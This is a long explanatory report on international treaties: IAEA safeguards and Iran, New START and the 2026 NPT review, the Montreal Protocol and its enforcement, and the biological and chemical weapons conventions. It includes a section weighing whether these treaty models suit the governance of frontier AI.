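On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance again because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. According to Grossi's report, published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. In July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency, although Grossi insisted that no country can suspend its safeguards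 obligations. He and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared them void in November.

The agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. About 42 kilograms of uranium at that level contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity, so the stock would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* adds that nobody knows how much survived the attacks, though the agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day before inspectors were due to visit, and that the agency still does not know exactly where the facility is.

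The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war. On 9 September the IAEA's Board of Governors voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against and can veto any sanctions. Iran's ambassador called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", and its president offered inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

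In mid-November Grossi proposed that inspectors return in gradual steps. They had visited only the Bushehr power station, in September, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. This does not prove that Iran is making a bomb. At the end of the month, Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

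The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, and their supporters can argue that safeguards had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium close to weapons grade. But the strikes also interrupted inspectors' checks of the most dangerous material, which are supposed to happen monthly and had not happened for seventeen months by November 2026. Other governments may also conclude that opening their plants to inspectors does not protect them from attack.

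### How much the treaty explains

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear threats, credits the NPT and the arrangements around it with preventing a world with 30 or 40 nuclear powers.

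The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Only five countries had tested a bomb when it took effect in 1970, so John F. Kennedy's first forecast of rapid proliferation had failed before the treaty could have done much. Membership is also a poor test of the treaty's effect, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build weapons, and American pressure helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

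Of the more than 180 countries that renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty, only North Korea has gone on to test one, and it withdrew before doing so. The treaty also gave countries a recognised way to prove that they had given up nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined in 1991, and inspectors then examined its records and nuclear material. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined as they gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Without a rule that most countries had accepted, the United States would also have found it harder to justify pressing its allies not to build nuclear weapons. The treaty therefore probably made a substantial difference to undecided countries, and much less to governments determined to have the bomb.

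### New START and the 2026 review conference

For decades, treaties between Washington and Moscow were the best evidence that the nuclear powers were keeping their commitment to pursue disarmament under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The last of these, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not (Good Authority, 2026). It expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the two countries' strategic weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

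Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia stopped allowing New START inspections in 2023, though both sides said they still observed the treaty's numerical limits. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Donald Trump let them expire, calling the treaty a "bad deal". His administration argued that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense while China was building up its forces without limits. China has refused to negotiate, arguing that it has far fewer warheads. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* gives estimates of about 600 for China and about 4,000 each for Russia and the United States.

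The parties to the NPT met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 for their review conference, which is held about every five years. The conference works by consensus, so any party can block the result, and this was the third in a row to end without agreement. Earlier conferences extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995 and agreed on a 64-point action plan in 2010 (Gaillot, 2026, *Is the NPT too big to fail?*).

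The immediate obstacle at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a line stating that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on keeping the line, while Iran rejected it and wanted the conference to condemn the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the text forward.

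Agreement would have gained the non-nuclear states little. The five nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament, and the final draft asked them only for "constructive dialogue". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear states that it was "simply wrong" to expect others to keep their obligations without keeping their own, according to UN Geneva's *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026). In 2017, similar frustration had already led 122 governments to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. The next review is due in 2031.

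Bad relations between the great powers do not fully explain the failure. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach consensus at the 1985 review, when their arsenals were near their Cold War peak.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits, but that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. As a modest next step, ECFR suggests that all three notify one another before missile launches. China might also accept a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, because it is unlikely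 to exceed that number.

### Whether the model suits AI

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from this system. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one of the fuller versions. An International AI Agency would check how each country regulates frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). Under a companion agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. As with the NPT, countries would accept inspection partly to gain access to a technology they want.

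Critics object that private companies develop frontier AI, whereas governments built the first bombs. This seems manageable for inspection. Private companies run many nuclear power stations, and safeguards still apply because each government is responsible for the plants on its territory. Belfield's agency would likewise depend on national regulators. But governments largely controlled nuclear technology when they negotiated the NPT, while much of the expertise in frontier AI belongs to companies that compete with one another and can lobby against limits.

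AI models are harder to safeguard than nuclear material because they can be copied. An accountant can notice that a kilogram of plutonium is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, and the copy works just as well. Belfield therefore proposes tracking chips, with a unique identity for each one, a registry and random audits. Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield finds that one to three companies dominate many steps in the chip supply chain, while each nuclear-related item under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Tracking chips could make it harder to train a new frontier model in secret, but it would do much less to control a finished model that was already circulating.

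AI also lacks a good equivalent of the significant quantity. Physics fixes the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb within fairly narrow limits. Regulators of AI have used training computation as a stand-in for danger, often with a threshold of 10^26 operations. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, a system that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, well below that threshold. Belfield accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if methods improved greatly or if developers could spread training across many sites.

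The nuclear bargain also relied on an imperfect distinction between power stations and bombs. The same general-purpose AI model may be both useful and dangerous, so sharing its benefits can mean sharing its risks. Restricting chips to approved countries could reproduce the division between haves and have-nots that many NPT members resent.

Finally, AI has had no event like Hiroshima that settled whether the danger was real. The Hugging Face break-in caused too little damage to do so. The lack of such an event may matter less than it seems, since Hiroshima did not produce an agreement in 1946, and the NPT came 23 years after the bombing. By Boudreaux and colleagues' argument, it matters more that rival powers see a common interest in restraint. The researchers consider this unlikely for AI until those powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

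*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works, defends the comparison against many of these criticisms. It argues that it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the IAEA, but it does not show that an AI agency modeled on it would work. Such an agency might also adapt too slowly. Companies can train a frontier model in months, while the IAEA took six years to strengthen its rules after the discoveries in Iraq, and countries may still decline the stronger rules.

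## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its members to stop making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The protocol applies the same eventual limits to every member, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars the others from having them. A large majority of members can tighten the protocol's limits without the consent of the rest. Every country in the world has joined, and members have phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

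### What scientists knew when governments acted

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they are stable and neither burn nor poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability also made CFCs dangerous, because they would last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules because it is soon released after each reaction.

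The hypothesis that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer was based on laboratory chemistry and calculation, and nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans anyway, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Other uses of CFCs kept growing while the forecasts changed. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16 percent, but in 1984 it predicted only 2 to 4 percent.

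In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty. Members promised to do research, exchange data and keep meeting, and left any limits on CFCs to a later agreement. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted immediate limits. The European Community, home to several large producers, mainly offered a cap on production capacity, which its factories were far from reaching.

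In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above one of their stations had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Some researchers blamed chlorine, while others suspected winds or the solar cycle. Because nobody could yet explain the hole, the negotiators of 1987 set it aside and relied on models that predicted a gradual worldwide loss.

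The science was not yet settled when 24 countries signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, and the preamble refers to "precautionary measures". Industrial countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from 1989 and cut it to 80 percent of that level from 1993, then to 50 percent from 1998. The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* made the last cut automatic unless two-thirds of the members, accounting for two-thirds of their total consumption, voted otherwise.

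Two weeks after the signing, scientists who had flown instruments through the hole reported stronger evidence that chlorine was destroying ozone, which was lowest where reactive chlorine was most abundant. In March 1988 a panel convened by NASA found that ozone had also thinned over North America and Europe. The cuts agreed in 1987 would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine. Members agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries, while developing countries had until 2010.

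### Expert panels and binding votes

At least every four years, panels of outside experts report on the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology for replacing the chemicals that deplete it. The technology panel includes many people from the affected industries, who know whether a substitute works in a real refrigerator. Governments use these reports when deciding whether to tighten the limits on the chemicals.

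Parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* allows them to decide by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. That majority must include a majority of the developing countries operating under Paragraph 1 of Article 5 and a majority of the other parties. The decision binds all parties and normally takes effect after six months.

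Suppose 90 developing and 30 industrial countries vote on a new cut. If all 90 developing countries but only 10 industrial ones support it, the cut fails because most industrial countries did not support it, even though 100 of the 120 voters did. If 65 developing and 16 industrial countries support it, it passes and binds the 39 countries that did not support it.

Under the original 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, so the biggest users could block a decision together. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced this test with the two separate majorities.

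A country that joins the Montreal Protocol accepts in advance that others may later increase its obligations, without another signature or vote in its own legislature. Such a rule is rare because states are normally bound only by obligations they have accepted. Under most treaties, a country that rejects an amendment carries on under the old rules. At the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a single objection was enough to prevent agreement.

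Members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, but adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A country that loses a vote can also leave the treaty after giving notice. Members have adopted every adjustment to the limits by consensus, so nobody knows whether a major producer would obey a decision it had voted against. The voting rule may still have helped, since a government that can be outvoted has more reason to compromise.

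### Trade, money and non-compliance

Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. For CFCs, the import ban began in 1990 and the export ban in 1993, and members also agreed to stop importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A country outside the treaty could be exempted if it proved that it was keeping to the limits. A member that rejects a later amendment is treated as a non-member for the chemicals it covers, which gives it a reason to ratify.

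Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person had ten extra years to comply. China and India, where refrigerators were only beginning to spread, still refused to join without financial help. In 1990 members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. The industrial countries promised 160 million dollars for the first three years and another 80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. If a developing country cannot comply because the money has not arrived, it can notify the Secretariat, and the other members may not start non-compliance proceedings against it while they consider its case.

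A ten-member committee handles breaches. A country can report itself or another country. The committee looks for the cause and usually recommends a timetable and technical help, but the treaty's member countries can also suspend a country's treaty rights, including its right to trade. Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs on time. Member countries restricted its exports, donors paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. In November 2025 member countries adopted nine of the committee's decisions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

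### How a trade ban changes the incentives

In the ten-country example, a country that holds back ends up 2 worse off, whatever the others do. A trade ban changes this because it costs an outsider more as the treaty gains members. Scott Barrett has explained the protocol's wide membership along these lines. Suppose an outsider loses 0.5 for each country in the treaty:

| Countries already in the treaty | Cost of staying out | Gain or loss from joining |
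|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | +2.5 |

When four countries are members, a fifth neither gains nor loses by joining. Once there are more than four, every country outside gains by joining, and the gain grows with each new member. The treaty therefore tends to end up with either no members or all ten. If all ten join, each gains 7, while a country that left would gain only 4.5, so no country leaves or incurs the penalty.

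Leaders need to persuade only the first few countries. The Montreal Protocol made that easier by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world CFC consumption, had ratified it. A country that ratified early did not have to cut anything until enough others had joined.

Outsiders also have to believe that members will impose a trade ban even though it hurts members too. Refusing to buy CFCs from outsiders did members little harm, and it protected their own manufacturers from competitors who ignored the limits. A threat to ban something members badly needed would be harder to believe. The effect of the trade ban is also difficult to separate from that of the fund, because China and India joined after members had both set a penalty for staying out and offered money for joining.

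### Tolba, Reagan and Thatcher

Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist who ran the UN Environment Programme, brought the governments together. He had no authority to impose anything on them, but in 1987 he held small private meetings with the heads of the main delegations and proposed compromise texts in his own name, so that governments could accept an idea without conceding to a rival.

The American negotiators, led by the diplomat Richard Benedick, were responsible for much of the protocol's ambition. In late 1986 the United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 percent, and its embassies lobbied governments around the world. The negotiators nearly lost their own government's support in the spring of 1987, when several departments in Washington challenged the American position. Newspapers reported that the Interior Secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested that people wear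 hats and sunglasses instead.

The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency defended the negotiators. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for a strong agreement, and the president's economic advisers concluded that the benefits of limiting CFCs far exceeded the costs. In June President Ronald Reagan sided with the negotiators against some of his political allies. Some writers have wondered whether having a skin cancer removed in 1985 influenced him, although the economic analysis would have been reason enough.

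Britain, under Margaret Thatcher, resisted deep cuts in 1987, as its chemical industry wanted. Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, changed course in 1988. She called a conference in London in March 1989 to win over more countries, many of them poor, and hosted the 1990 meeting where countries agreed on the phase-out and the fund.

Reagan's decision probably made more difference than Thatcher's. He made it before there was a treaty, when a weaker American position would probably have led to a treaty based on the European Community's modest proposals. Thatcher changed her position after the evidence of 1988, when producers were changing theirs too. Her change still removed a major obstacle in Europe and helped make the offer to developing countries credible.

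### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. For the next decade it considered the evidence inadequate and helped lead an industry campaign against regulation. It largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed less likely.

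In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. Early in March 1988 its chairman told senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts, but later that month, days after the NASA panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The new evidence was important, but so was DuPont's commercial position. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency to make it regulate CFCs. DuPont therefore faced possible national rules that would not apply to its foreign competitors, whereas a treaty would. Substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes once CFCs were banned, and CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue.

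DuPont had few reasons to develop substitutes for CFCs until campaigners, courts and negotiators made limits likely. Government action changed what was profitable, and the company's support then made stricter limits easier to agree on. It is therefore hard to attribute the treaty's success to industry support alone.

### Recovery of the ozone layer

Ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In its 2022 assessment, the scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

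*Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from NOAA, the American government's atmospheric science agency, includes the executive summary of the 2026 assessment and lists the full report for release at the end of the year. In November, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that researchers estimate the Antarctic ozone layer will recover in the 2070s.

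The same article reports that this year's hole reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, making it the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. Scientists attribute the difference mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, and one of them estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000. The size of the hole in a single year is therefore a poor measure of whether the treaty works.

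The treaty does not limit feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Governments exempted them because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that industrial emissions are now slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstocks, together with space debris, could delay it by up to a decade. Members discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do.

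The health benefits are large, but their size is estimated by comparison with what would have happened without the protocol. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), by IGSD, a group that campaigns for fast climate action, puts the number of skin cancer cases avoided in the hundreds of millions. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and an analysis summarised by IISD, a sustainable development research institute, estimates that the original limits will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

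### The extension to HFCs

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but do warm the climate. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, members agreed to phase down HFCs too. Most industrial countries must cut them to 15 percent of their baseline by 2036. *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (Braun, 2023) reports that the amendment is expected to avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

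World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). But 25 members had still not ratified the amendment in July 2026. Industry groups again helped to bring in the United States. Bartels reports in *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts* that President Donald Trump signed the American legislation on HFCs at their request.

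Funding has become harder to raise. Members gave the fund a record 965 million dollars for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the treaty's technology panel estimated the need for 2027–2029 at 1.23 to 1.69 billion dollars. In November, governments agreed on 695 million, a little over half of the lower estimate. Of that, 360 million is new money and the rest is unspent from earlier years. The Secretariat has warned that it could be unable to operate by 2031.

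### The illegal CFC-11 emissions

The protocol has no inspectors like the IAEA's. Governments report their own production and trade, and scientists measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, a scientist at NOAA, found that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The measurements indicated a source in eastern Asia.

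The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese manufacturers of insulating foam, and several admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. In 2019 researchers using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

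The Chinese government inspected foam makers, closed illegal workshops, prosecuted offenders and expanded its own monitoring. Annual global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes and by 2019 were back to roughly their 2008–2012 level. Scientists concluded that the episode would delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly if emissions stayed low.

The detection was partly luck, because researchers happened to have stations downwind of the factories. Many other regions have none. In November 2026 members discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade. A similar discrepancy remains unexplained for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that some chemical plants produce as a by-product. Atmospheric measurements indicate higher emissions than governments report, and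 members have so far agreed only to encourage one another to share data and to ask the scientific panel for more analysis.

### Why the model may not transfer

The ozone negotiators had an advantage because a few chemical companies in a few countries made most of the world's CFCs. This advantage may carry over to frontier AI, which also depends on a small number of developers and chipmakers. It applies much less to engineered pathogens, since thousands of laboratories handle dangerous organisms.

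Substitutes for CFCs were also available, or became available once companies looked for them. Most people kept their refrigerators and spray cans and hardly noticed the change, and the companies that lost CFC sales could sell the replacements. Companies that build frontier AI have no obvious substitute to sell if governments limit it, and for several of them AI is the main business rather than 2 percent of revenue. CFCs also gave no country a military advantage, so governments did not fear that a rival would use them to win a war.

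Compliance was cheap relative to the danger. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would cost the United States 21 billion dollars and bring benefits of about 3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. Barrett points out that the United States would still have gained about 1.4 trillion if it had made the cuts alone. The United States, the largest user of CFCs, therefore did not face the problem in the ten-country example. The trade ban and the fund probably did more to bring in countries for which the balance of costs and benefits was less favourable.

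Finally, ozone loss is gradual, so governments could begin with cuts that were too weak, learn from the expert panels and tighten the rules three and five years later, before most of the damage had occurred. That approach suits harms that build up slowly from many emissions, but it offers less protection against a pathogen or an AI system that could cause a catastrophe in a single accident.

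## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans germ and toxin weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans poison gas and similar weapons. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each applies the same ban to every member. But they give members very different means of checking on one another.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has 189 members (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*) and no inspectors. A support unit of about four people in Geneva organises its meetings on roughly 2 million dollars a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW has 193 member states and about 500 staff, according to UNEG, a network of United Nations evaluation offices. Its annual budget is 83 million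 euros, and its inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 39 countries in 2025.

### How members can check on one another

Governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) quickly because few generals valued the weapons, which act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, so the other negotiators settled for a ban without them.

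The BWC prohibits making or keeping germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A member that suspects another of cheating can call a meeting or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia complained in 2022 about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. Since 1987, members have promised to report each year on their high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but only about half usually do.

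Members of the CWC must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. They must also declare industrial plants that handle chemicals with military uses. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists. The strictest list includes sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use. The second includes thiodiglycol, which is an ingredient of some inks but can also be used to make mustard gas. The third includes phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War that factories now use in huge amounts to make plastics.

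OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that in 2025 inspectors visited 11 sites for chemicals on the strictest list, 49 for the second list and 10 for the third, plus 130 other chemical plants that could be converted to make weapons. They compared each plant's equipment and records with what its government had declared.

A member that suspects a secret site can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, vote to do so within 12 hours. In the UN Security Council, by contrast, a single permanent member can veto a resolution.

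No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, it embarrasses itself and clears its rival. It can also expect a challenge in return. The United States weakened its own commitment with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

### Why industry backed one treaty and fought the other

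American chemical companies helped design the CWC's inspections. Their trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised negotiators throughout the 1980s, and companies opened plants for trial inspections that tested how much an inspector could learn without seeing trade secrets. The industry's reputation had suffered when Iraq used Western-supplied chemicals to make poison gas, and companies preferred rules they had helped write.

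The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that did not join, as the Montreal Protocol had done. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that refusing to ratify could cost American companies up to 600 million dollars a year in sales. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

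Political leaders mattered too. George H. W. Bush presented an American draft of the chemical weapons treaty in 1984, as vice-president. As president in 1991, he dropped a demand to keep 2 percent of the American stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. That removed a major obstacle to agreement, because other countries saw the demand as an attempt to create a new group of privileged states.

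Between 1994 and 2001, members of the BWC tried to add inspections by negotiating a protocol under which countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants. A new organisation would visit some of these at random and investigate suspected violations. American pharmaceutical companies opposed the random visits. A microbe bred to produce a drug can be a small biotechnology company's main asset, and an inspector could take a sample of it on a swab.

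The George W. Bush administration rejected the protocol in July 2001. According to the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, this upended seven years of negotiations. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and of the US biological defence programme.

The first objection had some merit, because a government was unlikely to declare a laboratory where it was making weapons. But visits to declared sites would have kept cheats from using their best-equipped plants, and members could have strengthened the rules later, as the IAEA did after its failure in Iraq. Instead, in December 2001, the administration tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. Even with American support, countries might not have agreed on the protocol, because several developing countries wanted it to loosen export controls on biological equipment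 and Western governments refused.

The companies' incentives explain part of the difference. Chemical companies stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out of the CWC. Drug companies faced no similar loss, because the BWC was already in force and the protocol would mainly have meant visits to their facilities. President Bill Clinton had publicly supported a protocol, but his officials never agreed on a strong negotiating position that might have overcome the industry's resistance.

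### Why biology is harder to verify

An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to use it as a weapon, and making that much requires buying and shipping tonnes of ingredients. Production also leaves traces. In November 2025, inspectors in Syria found signs of nerve agents at one undeclared site, almost a year after the fall of the government that made them.

Germs multiply, so a country can keep a few vials and produce a weapon when it wants one. With unlimited nutrients, a single bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram and dividing every half hour would become about 280 grams of bacteria in a day. Inspectors therefore cannot track germs by quantity as they do plutonium, and no stock is small enough to be harmless.

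The equipment also has both peaceful and military uses. A fermenter, the steel tank in which companies grow microbes, can make vaccine one month and anthrax the next, and workers can sterilise it in hours. Defensive research requires dangerous germs too, because scientists have to test vaccines against them. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification of the BWC may be impossible for this reason.

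Iraq's case suggests that determined inspectors can discover a large biological weapons programme. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors used their broad powers to discover that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. That was far more than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run a biological weapons programme. But few governments would accept inspectors with such powers unless they had just lost a war, and a small programme might not need enough growth medium to attract attention.

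### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union violated the BWC on a vast scale, although it was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the treaty's official records. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

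Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In January 1991, American and British experts toured several of its sites and saw a chamber for testing explosions and far more production equipment than vaccines required. Their hosts denied that the programme existed, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

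The 1991 visits suggest what the rejected protocol could have done. The visiting experts recognised a weapons programme but could not prove it or make the Soviet Union stop. The visits still gave Western leaders grounds to press Moscow that they had lacked for most of the 1980s.

### Destroying the chemical stockpiles

Members of the CWC declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to the World Federation of United Nations Associations' *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Russia and the United States held most of them. Both missed the treaty's final deadline of 2012 because the work was expensive and communities near the American sites feared toxic smoke from incinerators. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the world's last declared chemical weapon in July 2023.

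No other case so far has produced such a clear result under inspection. Some chemical weapons remain in China, where Japan abandoned them at the end of the Second World War. By January 2026, inspectors had verified the destruction of 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items.

Inspectors could count only what governments had declared. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed roughly 1,400 people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. Syria told the OPCW that it had chemical weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026), and by the following year inspectors had verified the destruction of everything on the list. Koblentz (2026) notes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons.

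The inspectorate did notice that Syria's account was incomplete. From 2014 it reported 26 unresolved questions about the declaration, and by March 2026 it had resolved only seven. It could keep asking Syria questions but could not search the country, and no member demanded a challenge inspection. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN and OPCW team that had been naming those responsible for attacks. The next year, OPCW members voted over Russian objections to let their own inspectorate name those responsible in Syria.

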